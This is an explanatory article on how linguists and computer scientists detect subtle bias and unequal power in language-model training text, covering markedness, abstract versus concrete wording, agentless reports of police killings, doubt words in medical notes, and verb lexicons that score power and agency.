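# How researchers diagnose subtle bias and unequal power in the text that trains language models

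## What makes a bias in text subtle, and what does it have to do with power?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. It learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that, for large models, is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some groups have had far more influence than others over what gets published and which words describe an event, a job or a person, and this inequality leaves traces in the text. Slurs are obvious, but other traces are easy to miss, such as the phrase "woman doctor" or the near absence of a group. Researchers in linguistics and computer science try to find such patterns in training text, measure them, and work out which ones do harm.

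### How a pattern in the corpus becomes a habit of the model

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a much-discussed critique of ever larger language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, describes the basic training task as string prediction. The program receives a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have had a higher probability, and repeats the process with the next stretch. The corpus for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came to at least 570 gigabytes, most of it from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

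A language model can learn a bias about nurses from its training text without anyone writing a rule for it. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "she" in 900 cases and "he" in 100. The estimates that best fit those cases are 90% and 10%, so training pushes the model towards them. A real model also uses much more of the preceding text, so a nurse called Robert earlier in the paragraph would shift the numbers. If the model then writes stories about nurses and always picks the most likely word, it will write "she" every time, which is more lopsided than the corpus. Bender and colleagues expect models to reproduce the biases in their training text and even to amplify them.

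Developers call this stage pretraining. In post-training, which follows, they train the model further on selected examples and on feedback, which shapes how it answers users. Unless a study specifies otherwise, "training corpus" means the large general corpus used in pretraining.

### From "woman doctor" to slurs

Subtle bias is a pattern of wording, omission or selection that treats social groups unequally without any openly hostile or stereotyped statement. Bender and colleagues describe a continuum of bias, and at its subtle end they put references to women doctors that read as if "doctor" excluded women. Linguists call this markedness, where one group is named as a special case and another is treated as the default. The phrase "both genders", which leaves no room for non-binary people, is also at this end. Openly disputed labels, such as "undocumented immigrants" against "illegal immigrants"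 or "illegals", are further along. The far end consists of words that nearly everyone recognises as derogatory, especially racial slurs, though some people still use them.

Their best example of subtle bias is a writer calling a woman's account of her experience of sexism a "tantrum". The word makes the sexist conduct look normal and her reaction look like the thing that needs explaining. It also evokes an old stereotype of women as childish and unable to control their emotions. Yet "tantrum" isn't an insult in itself, and it can be a plain description of a toddler's behavior. The bias comes from using the word for this person on this occasion, so a reader has to know all three to notice it.

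This is why the simplest tool for cleaning a corpus, a list of forbidden words, misses so much. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a well-known web corpus, threw out every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them to do with sex, plus a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. Take three invented sentences:

- Two surgeons and a woman surgeon joined the hospital in May.
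- The council found beds for forty illegal immigrants.
- We don't want any [racial slur] on this street.

A list of this kind can catch only the sentence with the slur. If "illegal immigrants" were added, the filter would also delete court rulings and news reports that use the phrase, and every article that argues against it. There is no sensible word to add for the surgeon example, because each word is harmless on its own, and even "woman surgeon" is informative in "the first woman surgeon in the county". The list also removes pages that quote a slur in order to object to it and, because it includes "twink", pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

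A subtle bias can still be powerful. The linguist van Dijk (2012), in *Discourse, Power and Symbolic Elites*, holds that the most influential forms of control through language are indirect, because people find them hard to detect, resist or criticise. Van Dijk makes this argument theoretically, with illustrations, and does not measure how much influence a given wording has. Van Dijk also grants that readers bring their own opinions and do not simply absorb what they read. The argument is a good reason to look for subtle patterns, but the size of their effects is a separate empirical question.

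### Power, stereotype and representational harm

A power asymmetry is an unequal ability of people or groups to act, to be heard and to decide how things are described. Text affects the last two. In van Dijk's account, power over public language works partly through access. Editors decide whom to interview and quote, and they mostly choose people already in senior positions, who tend to be white middle-class men. They seldom choose immigrants, working-class people or children. Power also works through the wording of sentences. When politicians declare that they are worried about the crime rate among minorities, they assert their worry but take for granted that minorities are more criminal than other people, so nobody has to defend that claim.

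A stereotype is a fixed, overgeneralised belief about a group of people. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) say an utterance expresses a stereotype when it presents the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else, and treats some trait as the sign of a genuine member. The trait can be flattering, so praise for a "model minority" fits their definition as much as contempt does.

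Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out. Allocational harm, by contrast, occurs when someone unfairly loses a job, a loan or some other resource or opportunity. According to Corvi and colleagues, a portrayal is harmful because it helps reinforce a social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status, resources and opportunities than others. The representational harms they distinguish include stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group. Erasure is especially hard to diagnose in text because it often consists of a lack of representation, so there may be no offending sentence to identify.

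### Text about people and text by people

A corpus can be biased against a group in how it describes the group or in how little it contains of what the group's members wrote. Software built on text can repeat either fault. Researchers have often used one label for both, and the term "racial bias" shows how confusing this can be. Some studies of racial bias examine word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns to represent words, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. In these embeddings, names common among African Americans are closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans are. Other studies find that software for detecting offensive posts gives worse scores to posts with features of African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. The embedding result concerns how text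 portrays Black people, while the scoring result concerns how software treats what Black people write, whatever the topic.

Wikipedia has a gender imbalance both in the people it describes and in the people who write it. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person who wrote it. In the paper's Wikipedia training data, about ten million samples were labelled "masculine" for the person described and about one million "feminine". Surveys cited by Bender and colleagues estimate that women and girls make up between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. A campaign to add biographies of women could make the subjects more balanced without changing who writes the articles.

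Power here includes both the power to describe and the power to be included. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, think the word "bias" tends to hide this. In 2015 Facebook's software, enforcing a real-name rule, failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as real and cancelled their accounts. Miceli and colleagues accept that the data was biased, since Anglo-Western names dominated and others were scarce, but this diagnosis leaves out who got to decide what a real name is and whether anyone needed the rule. They ask similar questions about a corpus: who decides which data is worth including, and whose data can the builders safely ignore? Researchers cannot answer these questions from word counts alone. They also need to know how the corpus was made, including which filters (rules or programs that discard documents) its makers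 applied.

### What a study owes its readers when it writes "bias"

The best-known criticism of this research is that much of it never explains what is wrong with what it measures. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and classified each by the harm it gave as its motive and the harm its technique addressed. About 16% of the papers gave only a vague motive or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on the system's accuracy instead.

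The papers' motives and methods also didn't match. Thirty papers cited unfair allocation as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on word embeddings were especially prone to this. They would describe a hypothetical program that sorts job applications, then measure only associations between words. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as harm in its own right, rather than justify studying it by pointing to job losses that nobody observed.

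The survey covers papers on bias in systems and leaves out work that uses language technology to measure social bias in text itself, which is close to what a corpus diagnosis does. Its counts therefore do not carry over to corpus studies, though the argument behind them does. According to that argument, "bias" is a normative term, because calling a pattern biased means judging it bad, and a study that makes this judgement should state what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

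Software that scores posts in AAL as more offensive shows what the demand adds. A researcher can report the gap only as an error rate, or can spell out the consequences: moderators may remove more of these posts, speakers of AAL then have less room to write as they normally do, some of them change their language to get past the software, and the old view of AAL as bad English gains support. A researcher who spells these out identifies who is worse off and makes claims that others could check.

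Interpreting a single measurement also requires judgement from outside the numbers. For each common word in Wikipedia biographies, Dinan and colleagues divided its frequency in texts about one gender by its frequency overall, so a score of 2 means the word is twice as common there as in general. The ten highest-scoring verbs for men include "presiding" and "oversee". High on the lists for women are "cooking", "sexy" and "pregnant", but also "steamed", "towed" and "aground", most likely because English writers call ships "she". The same calculation picks out a biological fact, an accident of English pronouns and what may well be sexism, without distinguishing between them. In a footnote, Dinan and colleagues restrict their use of "bias" to the statistical sense, without implying that every difference is objectionable.

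Many papers have still failed to define bias clearly since the 2020 survey. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of those, 61 gave examples instead and 94 gave only a mathematical score. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reports a similar problem in research on culture, but reviewed only 20 papers, all from 2025. Ghosh and Wilson also warn against treating every unequal pattern as a fault. For example, a program that gives the old and the very young priority for flu shots is right to favour people by age.

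### Should a corpus mirror how people write?

Not everyone accepts that unequal wording in a corpus is a defect. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, written within days of the final version of Bender and colleagues' paper, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) agrees with most of their content but objects that they present a political position as if it were the only one. Goldberg sees at least as good a case for a model that reflects language as people use it, including "woman doctors" and slurs. On this view, a program trained without slurs cannot recognise abuse, and a historian who uses a language model to study a past society wants that society's prejudices left in. Where some wording is out of place, Goldberg would rather deal with it in the particular application than remove it from the model. Goldberg also questions who should decide which patterns are undesirable, and finds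 Bender and colleagues' list very North American and left-leaning.

These uses are real, and the historian's is hard to dispute. The argument is weakest where it treats existing corpora as "language as people use it." One reader, commenting on Goldberg's essay, points out that web text is not a natural sample of language use and that a model may exaggerate the patterns in it. Miceli and colleagues go further and deny that there is any neutral sample from which a corpus could deviate.

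The two positions call for different diagnoses. If a corpus should mirror how people write, "woman doctor" is a fault only when it appears more or less often in the corpus than in people's actual writing. The researcher then needs a good picture of how people write, including those who rarely publish online, and has to count it as a distortion whenever a filter removes one group's pages. If the aim is to avoid harm, "woman doctor" can still be a problem when its share is proportionate, and the researcher has to name the people it harms and defend the standard behind that judgment. Under either position, someone must first find the pattern, count it, and choose a baseline to compare it with, because even a corpus meant only to mirror people's writing has to be checked before anyone can call it faithful.

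## Which wordings carry unequal power?

Before researchers can count a subtle pattern, they have to know which wordings to look for. Linguists and social psychologists have studied several, some since long before anyone trained a language model on web text. *How stereotypes are shared through language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019) reviews much of this work and defines linguistic bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" that reflects how people think about social groups. The word "systematic" matters because a reporter may write "the man died" once for any number of reasons, but a newsroom that writes it mainly when the police did the killing has a habit that needs explaining.

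### The unnamed default

Markedness is easiest to see when a text introduces two people at once:

- The station hired two new presenters, Tom Reed and Amina Yusuf.
- The station hired the presenter Tom Reed and the Muslim presenter Amina Yusuf.

The version with "Muslim" gives Yusuf's religion but not Reed's, so readers learn that hers is worth mentioning and assume his is ordinary. Beukeboom and Burgers call "Muslim presenter" a subtype label, because it makes her a special kind of presenter. The group treated as the default is not always the more powerful one. English speakers say "male nurse" because they expect nurses to be women. Such a label reveals an expectation, but whether that expectation harms anyone depends on the role. A woman who seems out of place among surgeons is affected differently from a man who seems out of place among nurses, even though the grammar is the same.

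In some languages, the male default is part of the grammar. In French, "les étudiants" can mean male students or a mixed group, while "les étudiantes" can only mean female students. Linguists call the mixed use a masculine generic. A writer can avoid it by naming both groups ("les étudiantes et les étudiants") or by choosing a noun whose grammatical gender doesn't depend on the person's gender, such as "personne". English still has a few similar usages, such as "policemen" for a mixed force.

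Readers don't seem to treat the masculine generic as neutral, although schoolbooks do. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) summarises a 2008 experiment in which Gygax and colleagues showed English, French and German speakers a sentence about a group, such as social workers or beauticians, and asked whether a continuation that mentioned women or men made sense. English speakers went by stereotype and expected beauticians to be women. French and German speakers leaned towards men even for beauticians, because the noun was masculine. In a 2017 French survey, people asked to name a celebrity named women more often when the question used both the masculine and feminine forms or a neutral noun.

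Doyen and Todirascu then measured how often language models use masculine generics in French. They assembled a list of 16,652 nouns for people and removed prompts about particular individuals, since a masculine noun for a particular man is correct. They gave six models 10,000 general prompts without masculine generics and 4,556 prompts with them. A program picked out the masculine nouns in the answers, and another model checked whether each one referred to a person, because "facteur" can mean a postman or a factor. On average, masculine generics appeared in 27.57% of answers to the prompts without them and 78.55% of answers to the prompts with them.

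The lower figure makes the models look better than they are, because it includes many answers that don't mention people at all. Among answers that do, the rate was roughly 69% to 76%. On that narrower measure, the researchers found no significant difference between the models and two collections of human answers. When all answers were counted, one human collection had a clearly lower rate than every model, and the other had about the same rate as the models. The models seem to reproduce a habit already common in ordinary French. The six models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots.

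### From "A hit B" to "A is aggressive"

A writer can report a single punch as an event or as a fact about someone's character. In 1988 Semin and Fiedler turned this observation into the linguistic category model, which Rubini (2007), in *Increasing group entitativity*, describes as a scale running from concrete to abstract. It has four levels:

| Level | Example | What the sentence conveys |
|---|---|---|
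| Descriptive action verb | A hit B. | One visible act |
| Interpretive action verb | A hurt B. | One act, plus a reading of what it amounted to |
| State verb | A hates B. | A lasting feeling, with no particular act |
| Adjective | A is aggressive. | A trait that A carries into every situation |

Researchers commonly score the levels from 1 to 4 and average them over a text. An account with two phrases like "hit" and one like "aggressive" scores (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. Texts with higher scores contain fewer claims that a witness could confirm and more that a reader could apply to A's future conduct.

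The choice of level becomes a bias when it depends on who acted. *Communication of stereotypes* (Schoel and Roessel, 2014), a study of German and Turkish students at German high schools, gives two sentences about a boy with a Turkish name. "Cem does not know the answer to the maths question" describes a moment in a lesson, while "Cem is not well-educated" describes Cem himself. Neither is an insult, and both could follow from the same wrong answer.

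The linguistic intergroup bias is a tendency to use this scale in favour of one's own group. People describe their own side's good deeds and the other side's bad deeds abstractly, as signs of character. They describe their own side's bad deeds and the other side's good deeds concretely, as one-off events. For example, they might call a friend generous for giving a stranger five pounds, but say only that a rival gave a stranger five pounds.

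*Language use in intergroup contexts* (Maass, 1989) tested this in three experiments. In the first, participants responded on a fixed scale based on the levels of the model, so the researchers controlled how abstract each available description was. The results strongly supported the hypothesis. Because a fixed scale might lead people to make distinctions they would not make on their own, participants in the second experiment described the behaviour freely, and the same bias appeared. The third experiment examined the consequences and found that the choice between abstract and concrete wording plays an important part in maintaining stereotypes.

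Concrete verbs can assign more blame than abstract ones. "A hurt B" makes A the cause of what happened, while "A hates B" makes A less clearly responsible. In *Linguistic Intergroup Bias and Implicit Attributions*, Arcuri and Maass (1993) gave participants episodes of successful and unsuccessful interactions and asked them to choose between explanations using an interpretive action verb or a state verb. Participants preferred the more concrete verb for their own group's bad behaviour even though it assigned more blame, apparently because it suggested that the behaviour wouldn't happen again.

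Psychologists have two explanations for the bias. The first is that people use more abstract language for whatever they expected to see. In *Linguistic intergroup bias*, Maass (1995) asked 151 northern and southern Italians to describe behaviour that either fitted or contradicted the stereotype of northerners or southerners. They described the expected behaviour more abstractly whether it was good or bad. Another experiment in the same paper, with 192 participants, created the expectations in the laboratory and got the same result. The second explanation is that people are defending their group. In a 1996 paper also called *Linguistic intergroup bias*, Maass threatened the group identity of some participants in two experiments, one with hunters and environmentalists and the other with northern and southern Italians. In both experiments, the bias was larger among those who felt threatened.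 Expectation and defending the group both seem to contribute to the bias.

Writers may describe their own group's good deeds as signs of character and other groups' as isolated incidents partly in self-defence. If so, weak groups should do this as readily as strong ones, and the bias alone doesn't show who has power. The inequality arises when one group writes most of the text, because the corpus then contains many texts that favour that group in this way and few that favour the others.

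Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) notes that past research often examined one feature at a time, in sentences the experimenters had made up. *Linguistic Intergroup Bias in Political Communication* instead analysed real speech, from debates and interviews before Italian provincial elections. It added nouns as a category in the model, on the grounds that stereotypes usually come as nouns. The results suggested that politicians talk about political groups more as stereotypes than as collections of traits.

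### When nobody did it

English grammar lets a writer report a killing without a killer. The journalist Radley Balko coined "exonerative tense" for the way police statements and news reports do this when an officer fired the shot. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, ranked the available constructions from clear to evasive and built an experiment on them. Slightly shortened, their four headlines were:

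- A police officer killed a man.
- A man was killed by a police officer.
- A man was killed in an officer-involved shooting.
- A man died in an officer-involved shooting.

The ordinary passive, as in "A man was killed by an officer", still mentions the officer, but at the end. "A man was killed" omits the agent, the linguistic term for whoever performs the action. "Officer-involved shooting" is a nominalisation, a noun made from a verb, and it places an officer at the scene without specifying who shot whom. "Died" is an intransitive verb (one person cannot "die" another), so it leaves no place in the sentence for a killer.

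The researchers randomly assigned 2,402 adults in the United States to read one version of the same news story. Readers whose version had no explicit agent were 9 percentage points less likely to hold the officer morally responsible than readers of the active version, a relative drop of 13%. Their support was also 7% lower for discipline within the police department and 8% lower for legal penalties. An ordinary passive that still mentioned the officer made no significant difference to any of these judgements, which counts against the common advice to treat every passive as suspect. The experiment cannot show exactly how much of the drop came from leaving the officer out, because both agentless headlines also contained the phrase "officer-involved shooting", which may have had an effect of its own.

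At the end, participants retold the story in their own words. Of those who had read the active version, 92% said explicitly that the officer had shot or killed the man. The figure was about the same for "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", so those readers knew who killed the man but still blamed the officer less. It was 16 points lower for "died", which suggests that some readers of that version missed or forgot that the officer killed him. Participants also copied the grammar they had read. The active voice appeared in 73% of retellings of the active story, and the share was 35 points lower for the "died" story. One writer's choice of grammar can therefore spread into text by people who had no reason to choose it.

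To test whether real news favours the police in this way, Moreno-Medina and colleagues analysed the closed captions of US television news from 2013 to 2019. They used one program to identify which words referred to the same person and another to identify who did what to whom in each sentence, then classified almost 470,000 sentences about killings. They compared killings by police with gun killings by civilians. At least one evasive construction appeared in 36% of the sentences about police killings and 29% of those about civilian killings. In a story's opening sentence, where viewers are most likely to notice the wording, the gap was about 12 percentage points after adjustment for the victim's age, sex and race and for the station.

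The gap was also about twice as large when the victim had no reported weapon as when he had one, and the experiment found that wording mattered most when the victim was unarmed. The researchers found no sign that the politics of a station's audience or owner explained the pattern, even though it looks deliberate. They did find that coverage tended to be more evasive when the police department's own statement about the shooting was more evasive, but this is only a correlation, based on six departments. It fits van Dijk's point about access, since the police usually supply the first account of a shooting and reporters may keep its grammar.

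The study established an asymmetry between the police as an institution and the people officers kill. It did not show that this asymmetry depends on race. The estimated gap was smallest for Black victims and largest for white ones, but the difference between those two estimates was not statistically reliable.

### "Claims", "insists" and quotation marks

A doctor can write a patient's symptom down as a fact or as something the patient said:

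- She has had chest pain since Monday.
- She claims she has had chest pain since Monday.

When a doctor writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain, the next doctor learns that the first wasn't convinced, but nothing more about the pain. "She says" attributes the information and leaves open whether it is true, while "she insists" suggests that somebody had reason to disagree. Quotation marks around a word or two (his pain is "still a 10") can distance the writer from the patient's phrase. Philosophers use the term testimonial injustice for cases where listeners believe someone less because of prejudice. Medical records are a good place to look for it because one person decides how to write down what another person said.

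Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, examined about 13 million notes on 1.5 million patients in one large American health system. They looked for words that question a patient's sincerity, such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant", and for phrases that question a patient's competence, chiefly "poor historian", medical slang for someone who gives a bad account of their own illness. Word matching alone would have failed, because "he insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on the patient, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. At least two people therefore labelled each of 2,337 excerpts, and the researchers used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

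Fewer than 1% of the notes contained language of this kind. The odds of finding it were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in those about white patients, after adjustment for age, sex, insurance, department, type of clinician, and diagnoses of addiction or severe mental illness. The odds of doubts about competence were 50% higher for Black patients, and the odds of praise for being a good historian were 18% lower. Asian patients received less doubt and more praise than white patients, while Hispanic patients showed no overall difference. Contrary to the general pattern, accusations of drug-seeking were less common for Black patients than for others. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid the phrase because they know the stereotype.

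The same team had earlier examined a single internal medicine clinic, where they also counted quotation marks and phrases like "she reports". All the markers were more frequent in notes about Black patients, but only quotation marks were more frequent in notes about women than in notes about men. Much of the racial gap came from particular doctors who used such wording for all their patients and saw more of the clinic's Black patients. Black patients' records contain more doubt whether the gap arises this way or because doctors write differently about them, but a hospital trying to fix the problem would want to know the cause.

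For the larger study, Beach and colleagues left out quotation marks and "she reports" because doctors often use both without doubting the patient. A quotation may only record the patient's wording. Counting uses of "claims" also cannot show that a doctor was wrong to be sceptical, and the researchers say they are not accusing individual clinicians. Their evidence concerns a difference between groups that remained after they accounted for recorded differences in health and circumstances.

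Wording in a medical record can affect care. In *Do words matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and Lanzkron (2018) randomly gave medical students and junior doctors either a neutral or a stigmatising note about an imaginary patient. Those who read the neutral note thought better of the patient and chose more aggressive treatment for the pain. The experiment tested stigmatising language in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single word such as "claims".

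### Labels, and what a sentence takes for granted

Many people at a football match could be "fans", "supporters" or "hooligans". Beukeboom and Burgers point out that a label picks out a group and at the same time brings associations with it, and that even a trivial label makes people exaggerate how alike the members are. The grammatical form of the label has an effect too:

- Kevin is traditional.
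- Kevin is a traditionalist.

In experiments by Carnaghi and colleagues, which Beukeboom and Burgers review, readers took a noun describing a person as evidence of something deeper and harder to change than the matching adjective implied. A person can be a little traditional, or both athletic and artistic, but the noun "traditionalist" either applies or doesn't. Readers also expected more stereotypical habits from "a Jew" than from someone "Jewish". Beliefs about a trait affected word choice too. People who were told that athletic ability was genetic became more likely to call a sporty person "an athlete" rather than "athletic".

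General statements about a group have a similar effect. Psychologists showed this by reading preschool children and adults a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. For the same picture, some heard "Zarpies hate ice cream" and others heard "This Zarpie hates ice cream". Those who heard the general version were more likely to treat hating ice cream as part of being a Zarpie, and to explain a Zarpie's behaviour by its being a Zarpie. Because the group was invented, participants had no existing prejudice about it, so the difference came from the wording.

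Replacing an offensive label has limited benefit. Beukeboom and Burgers describe a "euphemism treadmill", in which a polite new term picks up the old associations and then needs replacing too. This has happened several times with words for intellectual disability.

Van Dijk's politicians, who worried aloud about crime among minorities, were relying on a presupposition, the linguist's word for what a sentence takes for granted. Compare two announcements about a council meeting:

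- The council will discuss whether the new hostel has increased crime.
- The council will discuss how to reduce the crime the new hostel has brought.

Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. "The council will *not* discuss how to reduce the crime the new hostel has brought" still presupposes that the hostel brought crime. To object, someone at the meeting has to interrupt the discussion of solutions and dispute a claim that everyone else treats as settled. That is hard to do, and people who weren't invited have no chance to do it.

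Negation can also reveal an expectation. "The cleaner wasn't stupid" and "the cleaner was clever" both praise the cleaner, but only the first suggests that the speaker expected the cleaner to be stupid. Psychologists use the term "negation bias" for the tendency to use such negations about people who defy a stereotype. Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2019) found this bias in all five languages they tested in *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance*.

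### Reading one paragraph for power

Critical discourse analysis is the close reading of texts for power relations, and van Dijk is one of its best-known practitioners. An analyst goes through a text asking who acts and who is acted on, how the writer names each person, whose words appear and with what verb, what the text takes for granted, and who is missing. At each point the analyst considers what else the writer could have put. The analyst then relates the choices to the circumstances of the text, such as who wrote it, who supplied the information and who had no say. Here is an invented news item:

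> A migrant was injured on Friday night as police restored order at a hostel on Mill Road. Officers said the man had become aggressive. A female resident claims that he "only asked for a doctor". The council meets on Monday to discuss how to keep the violence from spreading.

The description of the injury leaves out who caused it. The police appear in the opening sentence, but as the subject of "restored order", which also presupposes disorder. Calling the injured man "a migrant" makes his immigration status the main thing about him, when the writer could have used "a man" or "a 40-year-old electrician". "Aggressive" is at the abstract end of the linguistic category model. If the officers had said that he shouted or pushed someone, a reader could judge whether force was needed.

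The article also treats the two witnesses differently. It uses "said" for the officers and "claims" for the resident, and puts only her words in quotation marks. It calls her a "female resident" but doesn't mention the officers' sex. In the last sentence, "the violence" presents the matter as settled and implies that it began at the hostel, since it might spread from there. The article includes nothing from the injured man and gives no sign that the reporter tried to reach him.

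All this adds up to a persuasive reading, in which the item takes the side of the police without containing a single hostile word.

### Why the reading needs a count

A sceptic will answer that the analyst found what they were looking for, since every observation about the Mill Road item has a possible innocent explanation. Perhaps the man fell down the stairs and nobody yet knows why, in which case an agentless passive is the honest choice. The writer may also have used a passive to keep the injured person at the centre of the story. The hostel may house only migrants. The reporter may have checked the officers' account against a video but had nothing to check the resident's against. More close reading cannot rule out these explanations, because the paragraph doesn't contain the facts that would decide the matter.

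The police-killings data show how serious the objection is. Evasive constructions appeared in 29% of the sentences about killings by *civilians*, even though the broadcasts named the suspects. An analyst could collect hundreds of those sentences and use the same method to argue, just as confidently, that American television protects gunmen. The result about the police is informative because of the 7-point difference between the two groups. Moreno-Medina and colleagues say that the absolute level would be hard to interpret. They left out civilian killings with no known suspect because reporters had no killer to name in those cases.

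Researchers could test the Mill Road reading in a similar way. They would collect the newspaper's reports of injuries with a known cause and check whether the reports omit the agent more often when a police officer caused the injury. They would also count how often the paper writes that officials "claim" something. If it uses "claims" for every statement it could not confirm, whoever made it, that part of the reading is wrong. Finding that it uses "claims" for residents and "says" for officials, even when neither had any support, would support the reading.

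But counting doesn't replace reading. Moreno-Medina and colleagues took their four constructions from linguists who had identified them in individual texts, and Beach and colleagues needed people to read thousands of excerpts before a program could distinguish one use of "insists" from another. A program also counts only what someone has told it to count. Both teams' programs would treat "the tenant begged the landlord" and "the tenant warned the landlord" alike, because both are active sentences with the same agent and no word of doubt. The difference in power comes from the verb. To measure it, researchers have compiled lexicons that record how much power each verb gives its subject and object.

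## How is the power a text gives to each person measured?

Researchers distinguish verbs such as "begged" and "warned" by looking them up in a lexicon of connotation frames. Each frame lists what one verb implies about its subject and its object. With enough frames, a program can add up how much power the verbs give each person across thousands of pages.

### What a verb implies about its subject and object

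*Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) introduced the idea with the sentence "x violated y". The writer of such a sentence casts x as the villain and y as the victim. The sentence also implies that y dislikes x, that something bad happened to y and that y is unhappy about it. It implies that y had value too, since people don't speak of violating something worthless.

Each of their frames has nine parts, each positive, negative or neutral. Three parts are attitudes: the writer's towards the subject, the writer's towards the object, and the subject's and object's towards each other. The other six record, for the subject and object separately, whether the event is good or bad for them, whether they have value, and how they probably feel afterwards.

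To fill in the frames, Rashkin and colleagues paid online workers to judge 1,000 verbs that are common in the *New York Times*. Workers in a pilot had struggled to judge verbs on their own, so the researchers put each verb into five short sentences and asked three workers about each sentence. They averaged the 15 answers into a number between −1 and 1 and treated anything from −0.25 to 0.25 as neutral.

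The frames can hint at which side a newspaper favors. The verbs "attack" and "criticize", for example, tend to make readers side with the object. In the articles the researchers examined, right-leaning outlets often made Barack Obama the subject of these verbs, while left-leaning outlets often made him the object.

Sympathy and harm are different from rank, so Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) added two more entries, power and agency, in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*. Power is the subject's authority relative to the object. "He implored the tribunal to show mercy" puts him below the tribunal, while "he demanded the tribunal show mercy" puts him above it. Agency concerns the subject alone, and is high when the verb makes that person seem decisive and able to push their own story forward. Someone who "determines" things has more agency than someone who "experiences"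 them. A subject can have high agency but less power than the object. Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, cite "she amuses him", where the lexicon gives her high agency but gives him more power.

Online workers labelled 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency, with three workers per verb. They saw each verb with placeholders instead of names, as in "X rescues Y", so that a man's or woman's name could not influence them. In the examples in their instructions, X has more authority in "X vetoes Y", the two are equal in "X marries Y", and Y has more authority in "X salutes Y".

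The workers judged that about 73% of the verbs give more power to the subject and that about 78% give the subject high agency. Making someone the subject more often will therefore usually raise that person's score.

### From verbs to people

A lexicon describes verbs, and a researcher wants to know about people. To get from one to the other, a program does the following:

1. It parses each sentence, which means working out the grammar, and picks out each verb with its subject and object.
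2. It links the names, descriptions and pronouns that refer to the same person, so that "the manager" and "he" count as one.
3. It looks up the verb's power score, which is +1 if the verb gives the subject more power, −1 if it gives the object more, and 0 if it treats them as equals.
4. It adds the score to the subject's total and subtracts it from the object's.
5. It divides each person's total by the number of times they appeared with a scored verb.

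As a formula, with s(v) for the score of verb v and n for the number of scored mentions of person p:

**power(p) = [ sum of s(v) where p is the subject − sum of s(v) where p is the object ] / n**

Agency works the same way, except that only the subject gets a score. Here is an invented text to try it on:

> The manager vetoed the clerk's rota. The clerk implored him for another week. He fought her over it until Friday. He did not dominate her in the meetings.

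| Verb | Verb's score | Manager | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| vetoed | +1 | +1 | no score |
| implored | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| fought | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| did not dominate | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **3/4 = 0.75** | **−2/3 = −0.67** |

The first sentence does not count toward the clerk's score, because the object of "vetoed" is the rota. The formula does not account for the rota being hers.

The program scores the last row of verbs incorrectly because it looks up "dominate" and ignores "not", although the sentence denies that the manager controlled the clerk. A person scoring by hand might give both of them 0. The manager's average would then fall to 0.50 and the clerk's would rise to −0.33, so missing one "not" doubled the clerk's negative score. In a long text such mistakes may partly cancel out, unless writers use negation more often about one group than another. The negation bias in descriptions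 of people who defy a stereotype suggests that they sometimes do.

The method can handle passive sentences that name the person who acted. In "the clerk was overruled by the manager", a parser can recognise that the clerk is the person acted on, and Field and colleagues score her as an object. But if the writer leaves out "by the manager", the manager gains no point for overruling her. If a newspaper regularly wrote "a man was killed" when an officer had killed him, the dead man's score would fall and the officer's would stay the same, so the method would miss the act in which the officer had the most power.

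*RIVETER* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) packages these steps in a free toolkit, along with the lexicons for sentiment, power and agency, so researchers no longer have to build all this themselves. A user supplies the texts and gets a score for each person or group mentioned. People have since used it on Wikipedia's articles about battles and, in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (2025), on amateur stories based on a Greek myth.

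### Men and women in 772 film scripts

Sap and colleagues tested their lexicon on film scripts, which separate what characters do from what they say. Their program found about 21,000 characters whose sex it could infer from a name or a word such as "duke" or "actress". Only 34.6% were women. Women also tend to get less screen time and fewer lines, so the researchers held the number of words constant when comparing characters.

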